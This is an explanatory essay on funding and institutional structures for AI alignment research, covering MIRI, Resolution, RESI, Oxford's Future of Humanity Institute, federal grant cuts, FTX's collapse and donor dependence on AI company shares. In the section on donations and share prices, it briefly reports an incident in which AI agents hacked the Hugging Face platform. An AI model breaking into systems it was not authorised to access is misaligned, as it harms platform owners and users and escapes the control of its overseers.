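In 2018, Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon". In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), eight months after MIRI was awarded the largest grant in its history, he reported that the research had "largely failed", in the sense that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort.

Soares said the deadline was part of the reason. He thought that if AI as capable as people might arrive fairly soon, researchers making slow progress should switch to work with a better chance of finishing in time. A six-year tenure limit can also push researchers away from slow projects, but here the pressure came from the director's own forecast.

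Some MIRI staff did not think the project was finished and tried to rescue it. Others moved to different experiments, and some left because the institute was turning away from the work that suited them best. In theory, researchers whose employers direct their work ask for higher pay to make up for the risk of such a change.

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for a better plan. It gave some support to its old projects and kept its agent foundations team the same size. In 2023 its leaders decided that alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and that governments might be persuaded to halt the development of smarter-than-human AI. They had found the public and policymakers more receptive than expected after the release of ChatGPT. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) called public communication and policy change the institute's new top priority.

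Lisa Thiergart, a MIRI staff member, recorded her disagreement in a footnote to the institute's account of its new strategy. She accepted a short-term push on policy but thought research was MIRI's greater strength in the longer run, and she wanted it to hire more people for experimental work. MIRI deserves some credit for publishing her objection, but she couldn't overrule the decision. A professor who disagreed with a department's new strategy in the same way could have continued their own research.

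One reader objected that slow progress on the core problem was weak evidence that it was hopeless, because perhaps only 10 to 20 people had ever tried to develop an original approach, and many of them shared the same basic assumptions. The reader added that conceptual breakthroughs, such as Einstein's in 1905, often follow little visible progress.

MIRI may have been right to stop despite this objection, but its decision mattered more than it would have in a larger field, where other groups would have been testing different assumptions.

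Donors don't seem to have forced the change. MIRI (2024) said it didn't know how many of the people who had supported its alignment research would fund communications and policy work. It could go ahead without knowing because it had $16 million in reserve, enough for just over two years. It hadn't needed to hold a fundraiser since 2019 because it had received large gifts in 2020 and 2021 and reduced its research plans.

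By 2025, MIRI had a communications team and a governance team, and supported only a small amount of technical alignment research (MIRI, 2025). It expected to spend about $8 million in 2026, including $2.3 million on "research", a category that covered most of its governance work.

Unrestricted money thus left MIRI free to set its own agenda, and to give up the work that had attracted many of its donors. Grants tied to the mathematics would have given the director less freedom but might have kept more of the mathematics going.

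### What the freedom bought

MIRI's agent foundations work is good evidence that an institute can choose its own problems. No grant panel asked for the work, and MIRI continued it even though the main donor doubted its value after an extensive review.

MIRI's work on agent foundations has had a modest lasting influence. Duncan Sabien, a MIRI employee giving his personal opinion, wrote in the comments on *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser* that many of the team's ideas had become basic to discussions of agency in AI. He has an interest in saying so, but people outside MIRI, including the group at Dovetail, still work on agent foundations. They can build on MIRI's work because MIRI published it.

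Sabien also thought that an ambitious research push, which he dated to 2020 and 2021, had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing. This push may have been the private project or a late stage of it.

Bets like this are part of the case for independent institutes, so one failure shouldn't count for much against them. The more serious problem is that people learned so little from it. Soares said he didn't know whether the project had failed because of MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the underlying theory. Other groups should avoid the theory if it was wrong, but someone should try again if MIRI carried it out badly.

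Outside reviewers might have helped to separate these explanations while the work was still going on, but they might also have been a nuisance. The professors and advisors who found logical uncertainty unimpressive would probably have disliked a plan to replace gradient descent even more, and MIRI would have learned little from their disapproval. It would have gained more from a few sympathetic experts who understood the aim and could say whether a particular experiment had tested the idea fairly.

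Secrecy didn't rule out outside review. In 2016 MIRI had shown logical induction to Dewey and Christiano in confidence, and both wrote reviews of it. An institute that worries about leaks could make such an arrangement permanent, but it would have to find reviewers who were both trusted and independent. In a small field, potential reviewers are often the institute's friends or its competitors.

The fundraiser comments also show limits on what donors can find out. A reader asked for several years of budgets and outputs, or at least the hours spent on any project too dangerous to describe. Sabien replied that MIRI published no complete list mainly so that it could try many strange things, each with a small chance of working, without justifying every one, and that secrecy mattered less. He added that donors who wanted to buy a specific, known product should send less money to MIRI.

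Others asked him how he knew which projects had succeeded, and what they could infer about the team's competence from past projects. He offered some lessons, including that projects need an owner with a clear vision, but admitted that he couldn't help an outsider evaluate MIRI's future work. This is an honest description of research done with great freedom, and it leaves donors with little to judge by except their trust in particular people.

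### An institute that shares first

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) opened in Cambridge, Massachusetts, in 2026 with a very different attitude to publication. Its founders are Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner who co-invented zero-knowledge proofs; Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a cryptographer; and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety team to start the institute.

RESI hopes to develop definitions and proofs about the safety of superintelligent AI, similar to those in modern cryptography. Early codes were repeatedly broken and repaired. Modern cryptographers instead define what "secure" means, then design a system and prove that it meets the definition under stated assumptions. A proof that no system can meet a definition is also useful, because it shows researchers that they need a better definition.

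RESI plans to organize its research into working groups, each with one or more leaders who decide how to run it. Possible subjects include legal mechanisms and ways to check work delegated to an AI system. The plans give the leaders a lot of control and don't specify how much choice a junior researcher will have.

RESI also says that it values sharing ideas over being first to publish them, and promises to protect junior researchers by supporting their credit and careers. The promise is sensible because sharing early is riskier for them. If a junior researcher describes an unfinished idea to a visitor who then publishes it first, she may lose the one result that would have won her a job, whereas Goldwasser's reputation would be fine.

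An institute can record who contributed what, decide authorship fairly and write detailed letters of recommendation, but it can't make a university's hiring committee count an idea that appears in somebody else's paper. So RESI still has to consider academic incentives, even though it has no tenure track. It could avoid them only by employing people long enough that they didn't need another job, which again depends on money.

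### Resolution's $160 million

Resolution, another new institute, began with far more money. It launched as Sequent in June 2026 and in July announced a $160 million grant from Coefficient Giving, as Pirate Wires' *Resolution Lands $160M Commitment* (2026) reported. Its head, Geoffrey Irving, was chief scientist at the UK AI Security Institute. Daniel Murfet, another founder, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment at Timaeus, a smaller nonprofit whose researchers are joining Resolution. He is also involved in the Alignment Journal.

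Resolution aims to find stronger reasons to expect a superintelligent system to be safe before anyone trains it. Its founders don't know of any single approach that is very likely to succeed, so they plan to pursue several, combining mathematical theory, experiments and heavy use of AI research tools.

At Resolution, a handful of research directors will have substantial control over the direction, culture and hiring in their own areas, and will report to Irving. The areas will depend on who joins. This arrangement might have helped at MIRI, where two people losing hope was enough to end the main project. If one of Resolution's directors gives up on an approach, the others can carry on with theirs. But only the directors get this independence, and Irving can presumably still close an area.

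Resolution plans to publish openly and quickly by default, after checking whether a result could help someone do harm.

Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* describes a base of $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on computing needs and successful hiring. As described, neither part requires Resolution to work on a particular problem or produce a particular result by a certain date. These terms are much less restrictive than those of an ordinary project grant.

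The conditions could still influence the agenda. Almost a third of the money depends on Resolution hiring people and needing computers, which favors research areas that can use both. A small, long-term mathematics project that needed little computing would do nothing to release that money. Resolution aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years and doesn't currently plan to recruit researchers who still need substantial mentoring. Its founders acknowledge that hiring experienced people away from other groups could leave fewer opportunities for beginners.

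Coefficient Giving will be Resolution's only funder at first, though the institute hopes to raise money from others once it has shown some success. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation. Open Philanthropy's 2016 grant to MIRI was 1/320 the size and followed reviews by eight academics and four advisors.

Irving had a long public record and the funder now has years of experience in the field, so the quick decision wasn't necessarily careless. Still, a university department would probably take longer to appoint one assistant professor.

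Resolution's founders considered joining an AI company instead. They decided against it partly because they might find only obstacles, in which case they thought it would be easier to raise the alarm from outside. They also believed that safety research at companies had narrowed to too few approaches, most of them purely experimental. They worry that urgent work could narrow Resolution's own agenda in the same way.

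### Donors in place of reviewers

These cases support the objection that independent institutes are not really independent, because their directors have to please donors much as professors have to please reviewers. Donors are also fewer than reviewers and can stop paying without giving a reason.

Coefficient Giving holds much of the power. Its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025 to technical AI safety, security and building up the field, and projects more than $1 billion for 2026. The 2024 and 2025 figures are much higher than Transformer's count, which may have left out some grants. By comparison, the Alignment Project had £27 million in total funding when it announced its first awards, according to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*.

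A typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving took 12 days from the first conversation to approve an initial $10 million for an institute, led by the Fields medalist Jacob Tsimerman, that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety.

This could be very good for unusual research, because a theorist with a strange idea has to persuade two people who know the field instead of a committee whose members mostly don't. But if those two share a blind spot, she may have nowhere else to get that much money, whereas an author whose paper is rejected by one conference can send it to another with different reviewers.

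Besides choosing among proposals, Coefficient Giving's staff also encourage grantees to come back with bigger plans, and they consider it part of their job to help create organizations they think should exist. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) calls for founders to start ambitious AI safety projects and lists suggested initiatives. It tells readers that they could solve a critical problem that nobody has taken responsibility for.

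A list like this can be useful, because capable people often don't know which problems others have neglected, and a funder who talks to the whole field has a good view of the gaps. But founders who want money will look at the list first. The medical scientists in Myers's study mostly stayed close to their earlier work, but someone starting a new organization is less tied to past work and may follow a donor's suggestion more readily. An institute founded this way can be independent of every university and government and still get its central question from its funder.

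Donors in this field usually share the institute's goal of making AI safer, while a journal reviewer may have no interest in whether a paper does so. Pressure from a donor therefore pushes the institute toward the donor's idea of what matters for safety, rather than away from the subject altogether. How reassuring this is depends on whether the donor is right.

One researcher has helped evaluate grants for the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports many independent researchers. He thinks funders in effective altruism are much better than most academics at picking important problems and at asking whether a project would help if it worked. But he thinks most of these funders are worse than the traditional academic system at judging how well someone has carried out the research. He spends at most a tenth as much time on each applicant as a doctoral supervisor would, and usually has only the final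 report and perhaps an interview to go on. When the result is negative, he can't easily tell whether the idea was bad or the research was done badly.

An example with invented numbers shows why this matters. Suppose an idea has a 30 percent chance of being right, the team has a 60 percent chance of testing it properly, and the project succeeds only if both happen. It will then fail 82 percent of the time. A funder who sees only the failure should lower the chance that the idea was right to

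(0.3 × 0.4) / 0.82

or about 15 percent. A supervisor who watched the work would know more. If the test was a proper one, the idea is wrong, and nobody should pay for it again. If the team botched the test, the chance is still 30 percent, and another attempt may be worthwhile. The distant funder will tend to give up too readily on ideas that never had a fair test, and not readily enough on those that did.

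Funders can examine a large institute more closely than a single applicant, and an institute's results depend less on luck. But the evaluator pointed out that this mostly passes the problem on to whoever runs the institute. At MIRI, even the director couldn't say why the main project had failed.

### Money with no project attached

Unrestricted multi-year grants weaken a donor's influence, because the director doesn't need permission for each change of plan. MIRI's grants from Open Philanthropy, which were for general support and overlapped, show this fairly clearly. Open Philanthropy awarded the 2019 grant well before the three-year 2017 grant ran out, and the 2020 grant while it was still paying out the 2019 one. During those years, MIRI kept most of its results private and then abandoned its main project, and Open Philanthropy's published accounts of the grants record no attempt to direct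 the research.

A director's freedom also depends on how well the institute could manage without its main donor. If it has enough in reserve for R years of spending, and the donor covers a share s of the budget, then after a refusal the reserves would last

R / s

years, provided that other income and spending stayed the same. With two years in reserve, an institute that gets 25 percent of its money from one donor could go on for eight years. At 60 percent, roughly MIRI's position in 2020, the figure is a little over three years. With a single funder it is two. The director in the first case can afford to ignore the donor's opinions, while the director in the last case has to start looking for money at once.

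Spreading the risk among several funders is hard. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) lists several principal supporters of FAR.AI, another safety research nonprofit, including Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, but Coefficient Giving is also one of them.

MIRI appealed to the public in December 2025, and about 350 donors gave $1.8 million. The Survival and Flourishing Fund added $1.6 million, which it had promised only if others gave the same amount. MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026) then reported $2.9 million from an anonymous donor and $10 million from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and a main funder of Coefficient Giving. Moskovitz supplied 61 percent of the $16.3 million total, and the 350 donors supplied 11 percent.

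According to Resolution, the field may receive a large amount of new money from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic sells shares to the public. This would reduce the field's dependence on Coefficient Giving, but some of the new donors would have an interest in the companies that alignment researchers may need to criticize.

A donor can limit this conflict by giving through someone else. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* announced $7.5 million for the Alignment Project, where a government institute, rather than OpenAI, runs the process for choosing grants.

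Even generous grants may be too short for slow research. Coefficient Giving recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety group, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The Howard Hughes investigators needed four or five years to pull ahead. An institute that started similarly slow work on a two-year grant would have to ask for renewal before it had much to show, and its director would know this when choosing the project.

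Multi-year funding goes to the institute, not to its researchers. A director with five years of secure funding can give a theorist five years to work on a theorem, but can also reassign her after one year. The theorist needs a long contract of her own to be as protected from the director as the director is from the donor.

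## What ends research programs in each setting

A long contract protects a theorist only while the organization that signed it exists. University research programs usually belong to smaller units, which can close while the university stays open. Very few universities close, so their programs can look more secure than they are when compared with those at institutes.

### Nineteen years at Oxford

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) closed in April 2024, even though it had much of what alignment researchers hope for from each setting. It was part of the University of Oxford, and in its later years a wealthy donor let it choose its own problems. *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (Sandberg, 2024) is the fullest account. It gives the institute's side of a long dispute with Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which controlled FHI's hiring. Sandberg worked at FHI for most of its history and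 warns that his report is neither unbiased nor complete.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 as a three-year project funded by the technology author James Martin. At first, only the director and three researchers had salaries. They felt they had to write papers that other academics would recognize, and they sometimes worked on less relevant topics to bring in funding. From 2006 to 2008, for example, FHI took part in an EU project on the ethics of human enhancement. The researchers delivered what the contract required and tried to protect time for the questions they cared about more.

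Sandberg quotes a comment from FHI that, without unrestricted money, the institute had to seek academic grants for less important work, and that potential donors might then treat that work as a reason not to give.

FHI turned to AI partly by accident. In 2009 Bostrom began a book on threats to humanity's survival, and the chapter on AI kept growing until it became a separate book, *Superintelligence* (2014). FHI hired two technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, including Daniel Dewey, who later examined MIRI's agenda for Open Philanthropy. A university center can therefore take up a problem that no grant panel has asked for, at least if it has a patient donor and a director who wants to.

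Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. Researchers could then set up their own groups within the institute, which had about 40 staff shortly before the pandemic.

But FHI couldn't hire quickly enough to use the money. Appointments went through the faculty, and FHI found it almost impossible to hire senior people whose home discipline wasn't philosophy. After the funder and the university had both approved one small grant, it took 308 emails to get the money into FHI's account. In 2020 the faculty froze hiring and fundraising, and much of the £13.3 million remained unspent. In late 2023 the faculty announced that it would not renew the remaining staff's contracts.

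FHI's employment practices made the freeze more damaging. Because dismissing anyone at Oxford was almost impossible, FHI hired people for two or three years and offered extensions to perhaps 30 percent of them. This let it take chances on unusual candidates, but it also had to keep hiring just to stay the same size. If all 40 staff had been on first contracts when the freeze began, and FHI had extended 30 percent of them, about 12 would have been left three years later, even with no dismissals. The real figures were different because some staff had already had extensions and one large team left in 2021.

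Sandberg accepts part of the blame. He writes that FHI neglected university politics, misjudged how other parts of Oxford would interpret its messages, and kept an informal structure for too long as it grew. A philosophy faculty might also reasonably hesitate to take responsibility for dozens of people working on AI and biosecurity.

The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) still had its main donor, but Oxford stopped it from spending the money. This differs from the usual worry about institutes, which is that their funding will disappear. FHI is only one case, and a similar center at Cambridge, which FHI's administrator helped to start in 2012, was still open when FHI closed. Still, FHI's closure shows that belonging to a very old university offers a research group little protection if the department above it loses patience.

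### Where FHI's work went

FHI's largest team worked on AI governance, the rules and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI. The team began in 2017 and left Oxford in 2021 to escape the faculty's restrictions, becoming an independent nonprofit called the Centre for the Governance of AI. Leaving the university was safer for this line of research, because the team would otherwise have faced three more years of the freeze and then closure.

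Individual researchers also took their work elsewhere. Allan Dafoe, who had started the governance team, went to Google DeepMind. Jan Leike, who worked on technical AI safety at FHI, later led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic.

Sandberg considers these successors a success, though he notes that many don't resemble FHI or have different goals. A defined program with its own leader could move fairly easily, but it was harder to recreate a place where philosophers, mathematicians and computer scientists could switch subjects, which is how FHI came to study AI. One former member doubted that copying FHI's structure would reproduce it, because it had depended on particular people.

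Sandberg also points out that an organization can last too long and use up resources that would do more good elsewhere. He concludes that long-term funding with few restrictions on topic is worth more than a large sum.

### What tenure leaves unprotected

Tenure protects one person's job and salary, but it doesn't oblige the university to keep a center open, renew a researcher's contract or support a student after a grant runs out.

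Suppose the imaginary professor has tenure and leads two postdocs and four students when her main grant ends. She can keep working on her theorem, but the postdocs will leave when their contracts expire, and the students may have to teach to support themselves, which slows their research. Within a few years, she may be the only person who remembers how the group's experiments worked.

Tenure therefore protects slow theoretical work much better than it protects an experimental program, but the years before tenure discourage slow theory. Even a theorist's line of research may end when she retires, unless she has trained somebody to continue it, and training usually takes a grant.

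### The shock to federal grants

The National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds research at American universities, made about 11,380 awards a year in fiscal years 2021 to 2024. In fiscal 2025 it made about 8,650, the fewest since 1985, according to the Association of American Universities (AAU).

Fiscal 2026 was worse. With less than two weeks left in the year, NSF had made only 6,200 awards, about 46 percent below the earlier average, according to *NSF Over Billion Behind on Grants; IES Says Will Give Funds* (Quinn, 2026). NSF had committed $6.3 billion, compared with $8.1 billion the year before.

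Some of the fall has to do with accounting. NSF used to pay for many grants one year at a time, but now mostly pays the full amount upfront. Suppose an agency has $9 million a year, and each grant costs $1 million a year for three years. If it pays annually, it can start three grants every year. If it switches to paying for new grants upfront, the older grants still take $6 million in the first year, leaving enough for one new grant. It can start two in the second year and three again in the third.

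The drop from this cause should therefore be temporary if the budget holds, but it could still end a postdoc that depended on a grant in the first year.

The other main cause was a decision about priorities. $1 billion of NSF's $8.8 billion budget went into a central account that its core programs couldn't use, according to *美国NSF发放新拨款数量40年来最少* (文, 2026), a Chinese account of reporting by Nature. An anonymous NSF employee said most of the money was for a program on major research challenges, in areas including AI. An NSF spokesperson said the agency was concentrating on longer and larger grants. Longer grants could suit slow research, but fewer people win them.

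Shifts within the budget also matter. NSF's total research account was the same in 2026 as in 2024, but Widder (2026), a science policy commentator writing in *IMHO*, calculates that its six traditional research directorates lost $860 million, or 16 percent. The directorates for computer science and for mathematics and physical sciences each lost more than 5 percent. The other four, which cover the social sciences, biology, geosciences and engineering, lost larger shares.

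The social science directorate had made 84 awards by August, about 11 percent of its usual number. They were mainly in AI, cognitive neuroscience and decision-making, while sociology, economics and political science got none. A cut can change a field's agenda as well as its size, because academics who want a grant have to move toward subjects that still get funding.

NSF also canceled grants it had already made. Granted AI (2026) reports 1,752 cancellations, worth $1.4 billion, in April and May 2025, but it is a commercial site for grant applicants and a weaker source than the others here. In *Top U.S. science funder slows research grants to universities*, Garisto (May 2026) reported that NSF might also be limiting grants to certain universities, for reasons that weren't clear.

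The NIH spent its whole budget in both years, according to AAMC's *Tracking Two Years of Change in NIH Funding* (2026), but it made fewer awards and made them later. It made nearly 12 percent fewer awards in fiscal 2026 than in the year before President Trump took office, according to *New Analysis Finds NIH Awarded 7,400 Fewer Grants* (Knott, 2026). Figures cited by AAU show that only 17 percent of applicants won NIH research grants in fiscal 2025, the lowest rate in 30 years. At that rate, a laboratory that submitted four unrelated proposals would have a 53 percent chance of winning at least one grant.

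NSF also cut its new graduate fellowships from 2,300 to 1,500 in 2025. It committed more money to them in total but funded fewer because it set aside all three years' funding at once. Grant Witness (2026), a group that tracks federal grants, described this as a way to appear to spend the budget while supporting far fewer students. Scientific American reported that NSF's 2026 announcement eased some of the worry, but second-year graduate students can no longer apply. A student who decides during the first year of a doctorate to work on alignment may now be too late to apply.

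None of these figures separates out alignment research. Most of its American funding comes from donors, so the damage to it is probably indirect. Many computing postdocs depend on federal money, and people who might have moved into alignment from other parts of computer science need somewhere to train. A professor whose safety project has a private grant may also need federal money for the rest of the group.

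The shock weakens a common argument for universities, which is that they spread risk across many grants. Different panels choose the grants, but a single federal decision can delay or end hundreds of them.

### When a donor fails

Institutes learned in 2022 how suddenly a donor can disappear. FTX was a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, who had promised to give away most of his wealth. Its philanthropic arm opened the Future Fund that February to improve humanity's long-term prospects, including by making AI safer. By the end of June, the fund had made or promised about $132 million in grants and investments.

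In November, customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX couldn't pay them. The Future Fund's staff resigned on November 10, warning that the fund probably couldn't honor many of its promises, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. A jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud.

FTX's failure also hurt grantees who had already been paid. US bankruptcy law can allow a failed company's administrators to recover money it paid out before it failed, so these grantees didn't know if they could safely spend their grants. Researchers who had lost FTX money then applied to the remaining donors, which made it harder for everybody else to get funding, including institutes that had never dealt with FTX. Open Philanthropy paused most new commitments in AI safety and related areas while it worked out how far to raise its standards.

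The Alignment Research Center said it would return a $1.25 million FTX grant because it thought the money morally belonged to FTX's customers or creditors. The center had other supporters and could afford to return the money, so its work continued, including the project that became METR. An independent researcher living on one Future Fund grant was much more vulnerable. If that researcher took an ordinary job, the project may have ended without anyone recording it.

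The field recovered from the loss of FTX funding partly because it still had a larger donor. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, invited applications from people who had lost that funding. If Coefficient Giving had to stop making grants, the other established funders of AI safety would struggle to replace it.

### Donations and share prices

The next large source of donations may be the AI companies' own shares. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, told Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, that new giving might reach about $40 billion a year if Anthropic and OpenAI both listed their shares. He was describing what somebody else's model implied, though some later coverage called it his own expectation. He said he had basically no idea how much might go through Coefficient Giving.

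The model comes from *The third wave of American philanthropy*, an essay that Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe published in May 2026. Anthropic's seven founders have pledged to give away 80 percent of their wealth. Ransohoff assumed that they owned about 13 percent of a company then worth $900 billion, so the pledge came to

$900 billion × 0.13 × 0.8

or a little over $90 billion. She added about $60 billion from Anthropic's employees. Most of the remaining $220 billion or so in her total is the OpenAI Foundation's stake in OpenAI. If donors spend 10 percent of the $370 billion each year, they will give away $37 billion.

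Only one of the listings has happened. Anthropic began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, after raising a record $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). The shares closed at just over $97, 17 percent above the offer price (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Staff could sell 10 percent of their shares on the first day (Dina, *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'*, 2026).

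OpenAI has delayed its IPO to the first half of 2027. It is meanwhile trying to raise up to $20 billion from private investors and has lowered its target valuation from at least $1.4 trillion to $1.25 trillion, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). The OpenAI Foundation owns about a quarter of the company, so the lower valuation alone reduces the value of its stake by nearly $40 billion, about as much as a full year of giving in Ransohoff's model.

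Anthropic's first closing price implies a value of roughly $1.7 trillion. On Ransohoff's other assumptions, the founders' pledge would now be worth about $175 billion, nearly double her estimate. A 10 percent fall in the share price would reduce the pledge by more than $17 billion and annual giving by over $1.7 billion. By comparison, Coefficient Giving projected AI safety spending of more than $1 billion for 2026. Most of the founders' money will probably go to other causes, but even a small share would make alignment budgets sensitive to the stock market.

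Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, argues that independent scrutiny of advanced AI is coming to depend on the value of the companies being examined. Her main example is Redwood Research, which OpenAI brought in to help analyze a July incident in which AI agents hacked the developer platform Hugging Face. Redwood had received $36 million from Coefficient Giving the previous November, and Berger told Smith that organizations like it clearly wouldn't exist without philanthropy.

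The worst feature of this dependence may be its timing. AI shares would probably fall after a serious accident, when demand for safety research would be greatest. They might also fall if AI progress slowed, leaving alignment researchers with more time but less funding.

Adding donors doesn't remove this risk if they all hold similar shares. Suppose an institute has three donors, and each has a 10 percent chance of stopping in a given year. If the donors' fortunes are unrelated, the chance of losing all three is one in a thousand. If all three stop whenever AI shares crash, the chance is one in ten. Coefficient Giving is less dependent on its founders than it used to be. Cari Tuna, who started it with her husband, Dustin Moskovitz, told Stanford PACS that it directed over $200 million from other donors in 2025, which was probably more than a fifth of its giving that year. But if many of the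 new donors are Anthropic employees, it will have replaced dependence on its founders with dependence on the value of Anthropic shares.

### Professors who run institutes

Some researchers try to get the security of a university and the freedom of an institute by working in both. Yoshua Bengio, who shared a Turing Award for work on deep learning, remained a professor at the University of Montreal when he launched the nonprofit LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million from donors. LawZero aims to build AI that explains and predicts without pursuing goals of its own. In 2024, Jacob Steinhardt, a Berkeley professor and one of the advisors in Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI, co-founded Transluce, a nonprofit that develops open tools for studying how AI systems behave.

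The university gives such a professor a permanent job, students to teach and some credibility with people who have never heard of the institute. The institute can hire engineers whether or not they fit a department, offer better pay, buy computing time and start a project as soon as a donor agrees. FHI had such donors, but its money and appointments had to pass through the faculty. A separate nonprofit has its own bank account and board, so a department can't freeze its hiring.

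The arrangement may also make a line of research more durable. If the institute closes, the professor can continue some of the work at the university. The work can also move to the institute if the university becomes difficult to work in, as Oxford did for FHI's governance team.

A professor who also directs an institute has two demanding jobs. Many American universities limit outside work to about a day a week and often limit leaves of absence to a year or two. A day a week is very little time for a director who has to raise money and manage dozens of staff. Professors in this position have to neglect one job, take leave, or eventually give one up. Daniel Murfet of Resolution gave up his tenured post early on.

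A supervisor who runs an institute may prefer thesis topics that help it, and a doctoral student who depends on that supervisor for a recommendation can't easily refuse. If the institute withholds a result for safety reasons, the student may lose a thesis chapter. A university can reduce these problems by appointing a second supervisor with no connection to the institute and agreeing in advance on what the student may publish.

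A professor who holds both jobs also takes less risk than the institute's staff. If donors leave, the professor returns to a permanent post, while the staff lose their jobs. This security may make the professor more willing to attempt something difficult or criticize a donor. The staff might reasonably want longer contracts or a larger financial reserve in return. An institute that depends heavily on its founder's reputation may not survive the founder's retirement, even if the founder had a secure university job.

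### How long the work has to last

FHI was about four years old when Bostrom began the book that led it to AI, and twelve when it started its governance team. Few donors would have planned for that, and a three-year project that closed on schedule would have ended before either began. Institutes starting now may not need to last nearly as long if the faster forecasts of AI progress are right.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicted in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* of November 10, 2026 that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. It gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published the same day, Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expected rapid improvement, but argued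 that AI's effects would depend more on how quickly people and organizations change. They saw a widening gap between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. An institute with two years of money could last through the most important period if the AI Futures Project is right, while a student starting a doctorate now would finish after it. If Kapoor and his colleagues are right, the less checkable parts of alignment may need work for much longer, and a two-year grant would cover only the beginning.

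## What researchers report about each setting

Forecasts like these already influence where researchers choose to work. In March 2021, David Krueger, who had recently won a tenure-track post at Cambridge, explained in *AI x-risk reduction* why he preferred it to a job at an AI company. He expected a university post to look clearly better within five to ten years, so he thought only someone quite confident that AGI would come very soon should choose a company. He agreed with a reader who suggested ten to fifteen years for someone just starting a doctorate.

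Few of his reasons had to do with choosing research problems. He didn't want a boss, disliked coding and had more ideas than he could pursue alone. He estimated that he could train about ten new researchers in five years as a professor, compared with about three in industry. He also wanted to criticize technology companies openly. He expected his own technical research to make only a marginal difference.

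A year into the job, Krueger argued that people should give more weight to slower scenarios, because work might achieve more in them. One reader disagreed, arguing that if the field kept growing, far more people would be working on the problem in 20 years, so each person's work would matter less. The reader estimated that each decade of delay reduces the value of a person's work by a factor of 20, partly offset by a doubling in how much the work could achieve. By this estimate, research that becomes useful ten years later has to be ten times as valuable. Another reader guessed three to five times. Both figures depend on how fast the field grows, but two people with the same opinion of universities might make opposite choices because they weigh delay differently.

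### Choosing what will publish

In *Why You Shouldn't Do a PhD*, a former doctoral student in Germany describes the pressure to publish. The student worked on technical AI safety before quitting. In the student's experience, academics often asked whether a new idea would make a publishable and popular paper before considering whether it would make AI safer. Grant committees had favorite topics, and people crowded into them.

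A doctoral student at MIT who works on biological risks had noticed that some people in biological engineering put far more time into a very publishable project than into one they said mattered more. The student admitted to probably doing the same. This is better evidence about incentives than a count of topics, because these people weren't working on what they thought most important. But it is secondhand, and it comes from a field where a paper in Science or Nature matters enormously. The student thought machine learning was different, since researchers there can also earn respect with a widely read preprint or a popular software library.

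The MIT student warned that academic incentives "will poison your brain" and that this happens to the best people. The student was still working toward the degree, partly because it would make influential people outside science listen.

Adam Gleave, then a fourth-year machine learning PhD student at Berkeley, replied that he had found bad incentives everywhere he had worked, including in finance. One trading firm he knew of paid groups more if their profits were high relative to the risk of their own strategies. The groups swapped strategies until each group looked less risky, but the firm's total holdings stayed the same. Gleave advised researchers to decide what they want to do, then find a place whose incentives happen to fit. He also offered other explanations for the MIT student's example. People may find the publishable project interesting, or have put too much into it to stop.

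Researchers disagree about how much alignment work universities will accept. One commenter on *We Should Prepare for a Larger Representation of Academia in AI Safety* (2023), a post by a doctoral student in Amsterdam, said that computer science venues want papers that show something works or explain something already observed. The commenter couldn't imagine anyone publishing enough for a dissertation on aligning a fully autonomous agent with everyone's interests.

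Another researcher had often heard that certain topics were unpublishable but said this was rarely true, though authors had to work harder to explain and justify an unfamiliar idea. Both researchers could be right, because a student might manage the extra work for one paper but not for the several that a dissertation needs.

Steven Byrnes, who took part in the 2022 forum exchange, had worked in physics as a doctoral student and postdoc. In 2024 he recalled that physicists shared an unspoken sense of which topics were current, and that good work on any other topic helped a career about as much as bad work did. He also cited an alignment paper by Rohin Shah, Stuart Russell and others that he thought academic habits had stretched from a short blog post to 22 pages.

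Shah replied that the main text would have been nearly as long even if it had been written as a blog post, because the point needed the detail. Byrnes corrected himself. But Shah shared Byrnes's annoyance with the reviewers, one of whom had complained that the main paper contained no computational results. Even an experienced observer can misjudge which parts of a paper are there to satisfy reviewers.

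### How much freedom a student gets

Gleave found his own doctorate very free. He said that students are hard to fire, and that some advisers let them work on almost anything for three to five years. At the end, students have to convince a panel of experts they chose themselves that the result deserves a degree. But he said many students use the freedom to goof off. He also conceded that some valuable work falls between fields and doesn't fit the standards of any.

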